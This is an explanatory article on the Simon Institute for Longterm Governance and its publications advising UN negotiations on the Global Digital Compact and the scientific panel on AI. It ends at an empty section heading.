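# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's publications on international AI governance

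## The institute and what it publishes

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a small think tank in Geneva. It works on how governments can jointly govern advanced AI, also called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. Its readers are mainly diplomats and United Nations officials. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded it in 2021 to work on global catastrophic risks in general, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and narrowed its focus to AI in 2023.

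UN member states have since negotiated two texts that directly concern that subject. In September 2024 they agreed the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution created a scientific panel on AI and a UN meeting on AI governance. The institute offered advice during both negotiations, and most of its AI publications relate to one of them.

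### Origins and theory of change

Seifert and Stauffer met in 2014 as students of international relations. A year later they founded EA Geneva, a local effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many people in the movement are longtermists, who believe that the interests of future generations deserve great weight today. Longtermists consider existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, among the most important issues.

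The founders named the institute after Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who formalised "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions under cognitive limits. The choice fits their diagnosis, which was largely about how officials decide. Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, set out a theory of change that runs roughly like this:

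1. Civilisation can flourish in the long run only if humanity foresees and reduces global catastrophic risks and builds systems that survive shocks.
2. Policymaking, in governments and international organisations, is the most influential way people have of coordinating deliberately around shared values. Risk reduction therefore has to pass through it.
3. Policymaking needs better narratives about the future, institutions that take future generations into account, agendas that cover unlikely but extreme risks, and better decision-making under uncertainty.
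4. The institute would start with decision-making, which would build the capacity for the rest.

They argued for working multilaterally, that is, among many states under shared rules, because protection against a global catastrophe benefits every country and every later generation, so no single country has reason to pay for enough of it. Dangers like nuclear war also arise between countries. They also noted that longtermist policy groups already worked on the United States and Britain, and marginally on the EU, but hardly anyone worked on the UN. Finally, Geneva offered easy access to national governments, since almost all of them keep a diplomatic mission there.

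The founders planned no policy recommendations or advocacy campaigns for the foreseeable future. They intended to work in small groups, within the projects of established bodies such as the UN's training institute. They kept the effective altruism label off their work to avoid politicising it, but still put "longterm" in the institute's name, partly to guard against their own values drifting.

They also set mid-March 2023 as the deadline for a governing board to decide whether the institute had succeeded. The signs of success were that policymakers used its training and understood catastrophic risk better, that longtermists understood international policymaking better, that individuals improved their career plans, and that its research passed peer review. These are early steps toward reducing risk, and an institute could achieve them all without any risk falling. Seifert also conceded to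 a commenter that the measures were fuzzy because no baselines existed yet.

### The first year, and the turn to AI

In 2022 the Simon Institute reviewed its first twelve months in *Update on the Simon Institute: Year One*. It counted 18 events, 504 attendees and 14 published texts. Only Seifert worked full time. Stauffer gave at most 60% of his time and drew his salary from the University of Geneva.

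The review's most concrete example of value was a dinner in November 2021, during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, that brought Oxford biosecurity researchers together with senior diplomats. It cost $6,000 to $7,000 including staff time, and a grantmaker in the field said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That figure reflects the value of access to diplomats and is weak evidence of any effect on policy. The founders called their impact estimates educated guesses.

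The founders found that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to focus on progress, while others saw the proposed remedies as techno-utopian. Many officials understood risk distributions less well than the founders had expected, and asked why they should worry about unlikely disasters when so much was already going wrong. Each UN body had its own vocabulary (security, development, human rights), so the institute had to reframe its argument for each. COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine helped because they gave every audience a recent example.

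Other lessons were practical. The pandemic pushed UN events online. The institute had built a three-hour tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness, but diplomats were busy and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The founders concluded that they should reach diplomats through missions and existing training programmes rather than invite them to outside events. The institute's later AI training works this way.

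They reported that longtermists with experience of international policy thought the work fairly safe, while people who knew the UN less well worried more that it could do harm. The first group's experience is a reason to trust their judgment, though people who have built careers around international institutions may also be inclined to favor engaging with them.

The institute came to work on AI through *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out his plans for the organisation. The report used the term "existential risk", which the philosopher Toby Ord and staff of two research organisations had helped to introduce through personal contacts in Guterres's office. The institute's founders judged 17 of the report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals, and Guterres's office asked the institute to contribute to the follow-up. The institute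 held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" in support of the agenda, and participants singled out AI governance as a subject for the digital compact proposed in the report.

The institute changed its approach as well as narrowing its topic. In 2022 its founders still preferred general risk governance to specific threats, partly to avoid looking partisan. They also said that they made no policy recommendations of their own and that research would not be their main focus. In 2023 the institute filed a submission on AI with four recommendations under its own name, and it has regularly published policy papers since.

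### Funding

The institute had little money at first, receiving about CHF 144,000 (some $156,000) in its first year. It submitted six proposals to EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, requesting about $600,000 in total, and received $46,000. The funders worried mainly that the founders had little track record in policy work that takes possible harms into account, and they made the funding conditional on the institute taking no other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. The Swiss government agreed to give CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk governance, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects researchers with international organisations, agreed to give CHF 30,000 for the tabletop exercise. These sums add up to more than the year's total, probably because some of the money had not yet arrived.

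The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, had turned down an early application without comment. Soon afterwards, in the first half of 2022, it recommended $381,000 for the institute, a little over half of the $650,000 that the two founders had said they needed at minimum to work full time for two years. It recommended another $364,000 in 2024, $400,000 in 2025 and $143,000 in 2026, when it also listed $138,000 that appears to be a matching pledge.

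The largest single grant on record came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, which recommended $1,461,194 over two years for general support. It filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, and its undated announcement describes the institute as a think tank working on global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, describes the same grant as support for cooperation on "governing frontier AI". Apart from the Swiss grants, the institute has depended heavily on donors who already regard advanced AI as a serious danger. This places it among the many parties that lobby the UN with a settled concern, but doesn't show whether its arguments are sound.

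### How a UN agreement is made

The institute times its publications to UN negotiations, so their form depends a good deal on the stage a negotiation has reached. Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, usually run the process on behalf of all member states. They gather views from governments and outside groups, often in writing, and may circulate an outline. Then they issue a zero draft, the first full text governments see. Delegations go through it in meetings called readings, and the co-facilitators issue revised versions (Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on) until few enough objections remain for the General Assembly to adopt the text, normally by consensus. Outside groups have no vote, and their best chance to influence the text comes early, because a phrase already in the draft stays there unless a government objects.

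The Global Digital Compact began with a 2020 pledge by member states to improve digital cooperation, which Guterres took up in *Our Common Agenda* the following year, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Sweden and Zambia led the talks. In late February 2024 they released a paper of "possible elements", the technology-policy blog Project DisCo reported. The zero draft was out by April, and during its first reading a commentary in the digital-justice outlet Bot Populi urged campaigners to press for changes at once. Rev.2 was planned for early July, according to a notice for the Geneva Internet Platform's *Mid-Year Tech Attaches Briefing*. Leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future, as an annex to a broader political declaration. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) describes the declaration and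 the Compact's five objectives.

The Compact committed governments to creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), to assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), where governments and other stakeholders meet. An expert group advising the Secretary-General had recommended both (AEI, *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, 2025). The Compact left the design of both bodies open, so a second negotiation began. Its co-facilitators issued a zero draft on 19 March 2025, and talks were still going on in May, when Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) offered their own design for the Panel in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*.

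The General Assembly adopted the resolution creating both bodies on 26 August 2025. An open call for Panel members drew more than 2,600 applications, from which Guterres proposed 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, nearly a year and a half after member states promised it in the Compact. It launched a preliminary report on 1 July (The Next Web, 2026), shortly before the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva.

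### Types of publication and their readers

The institute writes submissions during the consultation stage, and *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* (2023) is typical of them. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks; the submission's example is ChatGPT. Before drafting, the institute read what other organisations had sent in by 31 January 2023 and tried to write something "maximally complementary" to it. The submission is a few pages long, and the first page covers the main points. It contains a summary, four principles, four recommendations and a table that matches its proposals to workshops and interviews the institute had held.

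Once a zero draft exists, the institute comments on its text. In 2024 it wrote seven pages on the Compact's zero draft. Schmidt (2024) summarised them for effective altruists in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, and noted that the UN had received hundreds of contributions to the Compact, from senders including China, Microsoft and private individuals.

The institute also reaches officials through studies written with UN bodies. It prepared *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), as an input to the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk. Publication under UNDRR's name gave the subject a standing that a two-year-old think tank could hardly have given it. Later that year, UNDRR and the institute took up related questions in *Hazards with escalation potential*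 (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report published with the International Science Council and a Cambridge research centre.

Much of the institute's work with diplomats is not published. Digital Watch's profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, lists a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, live demonstrations of AI systems, and workshops for delegates negotiating the Panel and the Dialogue. The institute also advises individual officials privately. In The GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, the host of a Washington event credited it with facilitating direct discussions with China. Its publications, which include a monthly newsletter, therefore show only part of what it tells governments.

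The main publications, in order of date:

- **2021–22:** *Policymaking for the Long-term Future*, a working paper on how well institutions fit long-term problems.
- **2022:** *A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies*, a model of policy change accepted by the journal *Complexity*.
- **2023:** *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the submission to the Compact consultation.
- **2023, by mid-March:** *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*, the 61-page study for UNDRR.
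- **14 September 2023:** *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, the joint report on what turns hazards into global catastrophes.
- **April 2024:** the seven-page response to the Compact's zero draft.
- **August 2024:** a joint paper on international scientific assessments of AI risk, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, published.
- **2025:** a report on structural choices for the Panel and the Dialogue.

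## The institute's case for governing AI through the UN

The institute made its case in four texts between early 2023 and April 2024. In two studies for people who work on disaster risk, it argued that AI should be counted among the dangers governments have already agreed to manage together. In the other two texts, it advised on what the Compact should contain.

### AI as a disaster risk

*Existential risk and rapid technological change* covers AI and biotechnology, which the institute regarded as the main technologies speeding up change. According to UNDRR's abstract, the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits, technology now changes faster than governments can adapt how they manage risk, and a global worst-case scenario is becoming more likely.

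The institutional argument rests on the Sendai Framework, which governments adopted in 2015 and runs to 2030. The framework covers man-made as well as natural hazards, and the institute concluded that existential risk and technological hazards fall within its scope. If so, the UN can start work on AI without negotiating a new mandate, because governments have already promised to reduce such risks. However, the framework is voluntary and doesn't oblige governments to act on AI in particular.

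The study, subtitled "advancing risk-informed development", recommends that governments weigh the risks of a technology or an investment while they plan it, instead of dealing with the damage later. In its Compact submission, the institute named two models for this, a framework from the UN Development Programme and Oxford research on "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

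*Hazards with escalation potential*, the joint report of September 2023, was an attempt to identify dangers that could grow into a global catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's trajectory, with recovery still possible. They acknowledged that the 10% figure is arbitrary. For comparison, they put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 0.1%.

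They began with a literature review, limited to publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They then surveyed experts linked to UNDRR about the 302 hazards in a catalogue that UNDRR and the International Science Council maintain, and used 254 of the responses. Other experts had a chance to challenge the method and the results in online consultations before the survey, on 9 September 2022, and after it, on 17 March 2023. The institute paid for the review and the survey.

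For each hazard, the researchers calculated what share of respondents thought it could escalate. All 26 people who answered on international armed conflict thought so, which gave it a score of 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people saying yes and 39 saying no. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses. These ten had the highest agreement:

- **Geological:** volcanic gases and aerosols.
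- **Biological:** deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms.
- **Technological:** nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices.
- **Social:** international armed conflict, and environmental degradation from conflict.

The score measures consensus and is a poor guide to how likely or severe a catastrophe would be. A hazard that a few specialists agree on can rank above one that many experts disagree about, which may be why the list includes algal blooms as well as nuclear winter.

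AI has no score because the catalogue had no entry for it. Respondents named AI and climate change as missing. Stauffer and colleagues therefore treated AI as a "transformative process" that can amplify the other hazards. For example, people could misuse it to design deadlier pathogens, and automated decisions could escalate a military crisis. They also called AI an existential risk in its own right, citing the institute's earlier study for UNDRR. The survey shows that disaster experts brought up AI unprompted, but it is weak evidence that AI could cause a global catastrophe, because the respondents were experts in the catalogue's hazards and the literature review selected work that already took such catastrophes seriously.

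The report is more useful on governance. Its ten hazards, along with AI and climate change, tend to grow exponentially, cross borders and overwhelm the usual emergency response. Governments could prepare for these features without knowing which danger will come next. Stauffer and colleagues illustrated each feature with a past failure. To show technology moving faster than the rules for it, they cited two research groups that engineered bird flu strains in 2011 to spread more easily among mammals.

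They concluded that no institution has the legitimacy to act alone globally. They also thought central parts of government should probably handle catastrophic risks, because these would further burden disaster agencies. This advice is hard to reconcile with placing AI under a disaster-risk framework. The Compact, which national leaders were due to adopt, was a better fit for AI.

### What the institute asked for in 2023

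The Simon Institute's submission to the Compact explained foundation models in a paragraph. Developers "grow" these systems more than they design them. New capabilities appear as developers add computing power, and nobody can predict which ones. Even the engineers don't know how a model reaches its conclusions, and they can't reliably align it with human values. From this the institute drew four principles:

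1. The problems of AI regulation converge, and so do the solutions. The Compact should therefore support interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a model.
2. Governments should balance expertise with democratic input. Companies and universities have almost all the technical knowledge, but AI affects everyone.
3. Someone must be accountable for foundation models. A handful of large corporations build the most advanced ones, no single country can easily regulate them, and the models' opacity makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm.
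4. Development should be risk-informed at every level of government, because well-aligned AI could do a great deal for poorer countries.

The first recommendation was to build up expertise, because the UN had too few people who understood the technical causes of AI's risks and opportunities. The institute proposed scholarships that would take experts from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. It also wanted the UN's planned Futures Lab to hire forecasters, and it wanted citizens' assemblies to work alongside a UN board of AI experts.

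Independent auditors can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose, but most of them work in the United States and Britain. The institute also wanted an international forum to coordinate them, similar to the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That is a modest model, because national nuclear regulators use the forum to exchange experience and to help countries that are new to nuclear power. The agency's weapons inspections are a separate system. The institute called audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to show that they can be trusted. This seems optimistic, because a company gains from passing an audit but has little reason to welcome an auditor who delays a product, and nothing in the submission would oblige it to accept one.

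The institute also asked governments to share information about AI incidents. A public record of harms would build trust and help countries agree on how AI systems fail, provided companies and governments reported in compatible formats. Poorer countries would need special attention because they often underreport incidents. Human rights bodies could press for whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI, who are often the first to know about a problem.

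Its last recommendation concerned safety standards. Bodies such as ISO, which writes technical standards for industry, could develop rules that differ with each country's values and laws but still work together. The institute hoped this would prevent a race to the bottom. As an example of what companies could contribute, it cited Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which it mistakenly described as a set of hard-coded rules. Anthropic trains its models to judge and revise their answers against written principles, and a trained model can still break them. A safety standard would be much easier to write and check if the rules were hard-coded.

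### Do present harms and loss of control share a remedy?

The institute bases its submission on the claim that bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations, inequality and the possible loss of human control over AI all stem from a lack of accountability and a lack of interpretability tools. People who worry about any of these problems can therefore campaign for the same solutions. This makes the claim convenient to present to diplomats, whose priorities differ widely.

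Much of the list doesn't fit the claim, though. Surveillance and inequality depend largely on who owns AI systems and how they use them. A government that tracks dissidents with face recognition would benefit from a system that it understands and that does exactly what it is told, so better interpretability and control could make that harm worse. Loss of control is close to the opposite problem, in which a system does something that none of its operators wanted.

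Remedies can also conflict. In the Compact, governments committed to spreading open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. This gives more people access and reduces a few companies' control over AI, but nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers the best reply, treating existential risk as something that can accumulate. On this view, smaller AI disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Once these are fragile enough, a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one system to the next and end in irreversible collapse. Even someone who cares only about existential risk would then have a reason to fight misinformation today. The account resembles Stauffer and colleagues' work on cascading hazards.

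But it connects present and future harms through their consequences, while the institute's claim was about their causes. It is easier to defend a narrower version of that claim, which is that audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection help people notice many kinds of failure, whatever the cause. Most of the institute's recommendations rely only on this narrower version. The emphasis on interpretability relies on the stronger one, so the objection weakens it most.

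### Several light mechanisms instead of one agency

The institute assigned each task in its four recommendations to a forum, a standards body or an existing part of the UN, none of which would have authority over governments or companies. Guterres was at the time a prominent advocate of a more ambitious plan, a global body to deal with the existential risks of foundation models, as Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* recounts.

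By 2024 the institute was describing its goal as a "regime complex", a political science term for a set of overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. AI already has something like one. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists, among other parts, the G7's work, the EU's AI legislation, a network of national safety institutes, a binding Council of Europe convention, the standards bodies and the Compact.

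A networked system lets willing countries start without waiting for the rest, and a deadlock in one forum doesn't stop work in the others. Brookings also favoured a networked approach. It praised the UN's expert advisers for promising one in their interim report, and criticised a leaked draft of their final report for departing from it.

Dividing governance among many forums also has considerable disadvantages. Governments and companies can favour whichever forum demands least of them, and nobody is responsible for issues that no forum covers. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Since nearly every country is already a UN member, this is the strongest argument for giving the UN a place in the system, though it doesn't show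 that the UN should run the rest of it.

### The response to the zero draft

Komaitis (2024) noted in *The GDC zero draft* that the co-facilitators released the Compact's zero draft on 1 April 2024 and that discussions were under way by 5 April. The institute published its response before the end of April. This account relies on Schmidt's summary of that response. He called the summary imperfect, and it leaves out most of the institute's reasoning.

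Schmidt counts four new bodies or mechanisms in the draft without naming them. The text that Digital Watch published has three in its chapter on AI:

- **A scientific panel** that would report every six months and give early warning where necessary.
- **An annual global dialogue** on AI governance, with experts from national AI safety institutes among the participants.
- **A global fund** for AI and emerging technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025, all from voluntary contributions.

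The fourth could be either an advisory service on digital human rights or an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate work on digital technology, both of which are proposed elsewhere in the draft.

The institute praised the draft for being ambitious and precise where such texts are often vague. It also welcomed the co-facilitators' aim to strengthen existing bodies rather than duplicate them, which is what a regime complex needs. It then named four gaps.

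**Narrow and advanced AI.** The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted governments to distinguish narrow systems, which do one kind of task, from advanced ones, so that they could take precautions with the dangerous systems and share the benefits of the others more freely. Stauffacher later made a similar proposal for separate layers of governance for access to AI and for extreme risks. The distinction is compatible with the institute's belief that problems and solutions converge, because the 2023 submission dealt only with foundation models. But the line is hard to draw, because a general-purpose model can also do the narrow jobs.

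The institute asked governments to agree on red lines, thresholds beyond which AI would pose an unacceptable risk. Schmidt's summary gives no examples. A workable red line needs a measurable capability and a decision about what happens when a system crosses it, so this request depends on the auditors and standards the institute had asked for the year before.

**The Global South's part in the supply chain.** The institute wanted the Compact to acknowledge how much developing countries contribute to making AI, for instance by supplying minerals and much of the labour for labelling data. Countries that the text recognises as suppliers have a better claim to a share of the benefits than those it mentions only as recipients of aid. Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to the draft in *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet*. They noted the draft's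 commitment to the equitable participation of all states and people, but their concern was the concentration of power in the digital economy.

The draft didn't specify where or how the international community would make decisions on AI. The panel would assess evidence and the dialogue would build shared understanding, but neither could settle a disagreement between governments. This is probably the most important of the four gaps, because without a place to make decisions, nobody can agree on red lines either.

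### What governments adopted

The table compares the institute's four recommendations from 2023 and its four requests from 2024 with the Compact's adopted text.

| What the institute asked for | What the Compact contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Training, data and computing power for developing countries, but no scholarships, UN forecasters or citizens' assemblies | Present, without the details |
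| A forum of AI auditors | A call for technology companies to commit to "auditable public reports", in the chapter on online safety | Weakened |
| Sharing of AI incidents, and whistleblowing rights | Nothing | Absent |
| Interoperable safety standards | A call on standards bodies to develop interoperable AI standards that uphold safety | Present |
| A distinction between narrow and advanced AI | One category, "artificial intelligence systems" | Absent |
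| Red lines | Nothing | Absent |
| Recognition of the Global South's part in the supply chain | Developing countries as partners and recipients of support | Absent |
| A place where governments decide | A Panel that assesses and a Dialogue that discusses | Absent |

Governments filled none of the four gaps the institute pointed out in April. The two requests that survived were the least controversial, and the zero draft already covered both subjects. The wording on standards did move in the institute's direction. The draft called for "harmonization", while the final text calls for "interoperable" standards, which leaves more room for national differences. Diplomats use "interoperable" constantly, so the change is weak evidence that the institute caused it.

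The adopted text reflects only some of the institute's principles. It endorses a "risk-based approach" to AI governance and promises accountability and human oversight. But governments removed the draft's statement that AI systems should be "explainable", which was the closest the draft came to the institute's point about interpretability. They also removed a reference to international agreements on liability.

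Some of what the institute had praised also became weaker. The UN's "central role" in supporting AI governance became an "important role". The Panel lost its six-monthly reports and its early-warning role. The Dialogue was no longer explicitly annual, would take place alongside other UN meetings, and had no named role for safety institutes. A request that the Secretary-General develop options for voluntary financing replaced the $100 million fund. Funding was still a problem in July 2026, when the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the first Dialogue that AI commitments needed financing and measurable progress.

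The Compact also applies only to the "non-military domain", which excludes several dangers in the hazards report, such as autonomous weapons and AI that escalates a military crisis.

Some of the subjects missing from the Compact have since come up in other forums. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that campaigners presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly in September 2025. It also mentions an expert workshop on AI incidents, which was connected to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Incident sharing was also a topic at a French-led summit in 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. Most UN members had no seat there. Their next chance to add these subjects to the Compact is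 its high-level review, which governments scheduled for the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

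## How a scientific panel on AI should be built

In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI but did not settle who would sit on it, how often it would report or whether they would approve its findings. These choices were hard because such a panel has to report fast enough to keep up with the technology, be scientifically credible and produce findings that governments accept as a basis for action, and these aims conflict.

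### Why the climate model is too slow

The usual model is the IPCC, which assesses climate science for the UN. Its authors review the peer-reviewed literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which leaves those governments little room to dispute the science afterwards.

The drawback of the IPCC's process is that it is slow. One cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. On that schedule, an assessment that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would come out between late 2028 and late 2029, when most of the systems it described would be long out of use.

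Government approval can also affect what a report concludes. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Reports on AI would probably be more exposed to this, because there is less settled evidence and authors have to estimate how likely various futures are.

### Two reports instead of one

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single institution could achieve all three aims. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group held in July 2024, while governments were still negotiating the Compact. The institute's founders, Seifert and Stauffer, are among its 24 authors. The paper includes a warning that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point, so it can't be read as the institute's own policy.

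The proposal has two tracks. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC. A separate body would publish a report at least once a year only on the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control its text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions.

Pouget and colleagues had several reasons for keeping a report on AI's dangers separate from a broader report on AI. Many governments, including those of China and France, care at least as much about building their own AI industries as about the dangers, and would be frustrated if the only report were about the dangers. A single report on everything would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might object that it diluted the discussion of risk.

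Officials who help write a report are more likely to use it, but they slow it down and may soften it. The UN also lacked technical staff comparable to those at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had supported an earlier report. If the UN ran both tracks, political pressure on one could spread to the other.

That earlier report was the model for the scientists' track. Britain commissioned it in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and gave full editorial control to its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version was ready six months later, which is good evidence that scientists can work quickly when governments don't have to approve the text. The report also had limits. It covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Ireland's representative formally dissented because the report's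 tone seemed too negative.

No existing organisation was an ideal host for a permanent version. The OECD had long experience producing yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely ever to be an equal partner there. The new network of national AI safety institutes had the expertise but even fewer members. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was the most inclusive but had unreliable funding.

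The choice of host is the weak point of the whole scheme. Developing countries might dismiss a report on advanced AI if it comes from a group they don't belong to, however good the science is. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN should formally request the scientists' reports and that the two bodies should share some of their experts. Because of the risk of rejection, they also thought the UN should not rely on the outside report alone. If the world could have only one process, they thought a UN-led scientific report was probably the most viable.

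### What the institute wanted from the Panel

The two-track plan suits the institute's preference for a regime complex, in which several bodies divide the work. But in 2025 the institute put most of its effort into the UN track, including a report on the design of the Panel and the Dialogue. Digital Watch describes the report only as an outline of "structural considerations" and lists no options or recommendations from it.

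The Simon Institute's staff visited San Francisco during the negotiations. According to the Luma event notice, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, they were focused until September 2025 on establishing a panel that could "rapidly build consensus on emerging capabilities and risks", support evidence-based dialogue between countries, and win the backing of both the United States and China.

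Experts disagree about where AI is heading, so a panel that has to reach consensus quickly may make only statements that nobody disputes. A panel could also have the backing of the two leading AI powers without being accepted by the UN's whole membership, or the reverse.

### A council of governments above the experts

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed the most detailed rival design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Trager had also been a core contributor to the two-track paper, but here the three tried to combine speed, science and politics in one body, with a separate layer for each.

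A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would head the panel. Each region would get three or four seats, the rest would be open to any country, and by custom the leading AI powers would always be included. Below the council, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. Four working groups would supply material for the report on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

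The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Any member could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes in a council of 40. No single government could therefore force a change or delay publication, as it can in a body that requires consensus. The working groups would also publish their own reports every six months as preliminary drafts, before the council had seen the annual report.

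Morse and colleagues argued that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have approved. They pointed to the councils that run the International Civil Aviation Organization, with 36 states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, with 35. Those precedents are only partly relevant because both councils oversee organisations that set standards and do practical work, and neither exists mainly to approve a summary of disputed science. The two-thirds rule would also allow 14 governments acting together to block the final report, which would need 27 votes.

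The design handles disagreement better than the institute's stated aim does. Experts would report every credible position, so they could publish on time without first settling their disputes, and readers would see how uncertain the evidence was.

### What the General Assembly decided

Morse and colleagues published their proposal on 2 May 2025, the date of the zero draft's fourth reading in the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. That draft already had two layers, an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20. Governments dropped both the layers and the idea of a council, and settled on a single panel of 40 experts in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

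| | UN report in the two-track plan | Scientists' report in the two-track plan | Morse and colleagues | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | AI's risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | AI's risks and benefits | AI's risks, opportunities and impacts, except military ones |
| **Frequency** | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, with six-monthly reports | Yearly, with optional briefs |
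| **Government approval** | Yes | No | Yes, by two thirds of 40 states | None required |

Government influence was the most contentious question. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts, while developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The developed countries largely won. The Secretary-General proposes the members, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. After that, governments can question the co-chairs up to twice a year but have no power over the text.

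The result resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing its approval. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model and thought it would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee does not address the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas AI changes quickly and is closely tied to trade and security. They feared that a purely scientific process inside the UN would dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

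The resolution serves the institute's aims on speed well. A yearly report with no approval stage is about as fast as a UN assessment could be. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs between reports, which partly makes up for the early-warning role that governments removed from the Compact. However, Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

Panel members serve in their personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. UN employees can't join, but company employees can, and Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Morse and colleagues would have kept such people off the expert committee and allowed up to three in each working group. Company employees give the Panel some knowledge of what companies are building, but make it somewhat less credible when it assesses those companies' products.

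No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China can have at most four seats between them. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the nationality limit was added to the text in late June, along with the ban on UN staff. The limit makes the Panel more representative, but it also excludes many of the people who best understand the emerging capabilities the Panel is meant to judge. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warns that powerful states could still quietly influence appointments.

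The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the talks. Rev.2 of the draft resolution mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. Rev.3 limited the resolution itself to that domain, and Rev.4 extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Governments adopted the Rev.4 wording. The exclusion may have made the Panel easier for military powers to accept, but it prevents the Panel from assessing military dangers, which the Compact also leaves out.

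The resolution doesn't specify how the Panel should choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. Oweke attributes the gap to governments' failure to agree on more, and points out that 40 experts who meet mostly online now have to write the rules themselves. The Panel also has no budget of its own. The UN must support it from existing resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies, provided they are made public.

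### The vote on the members

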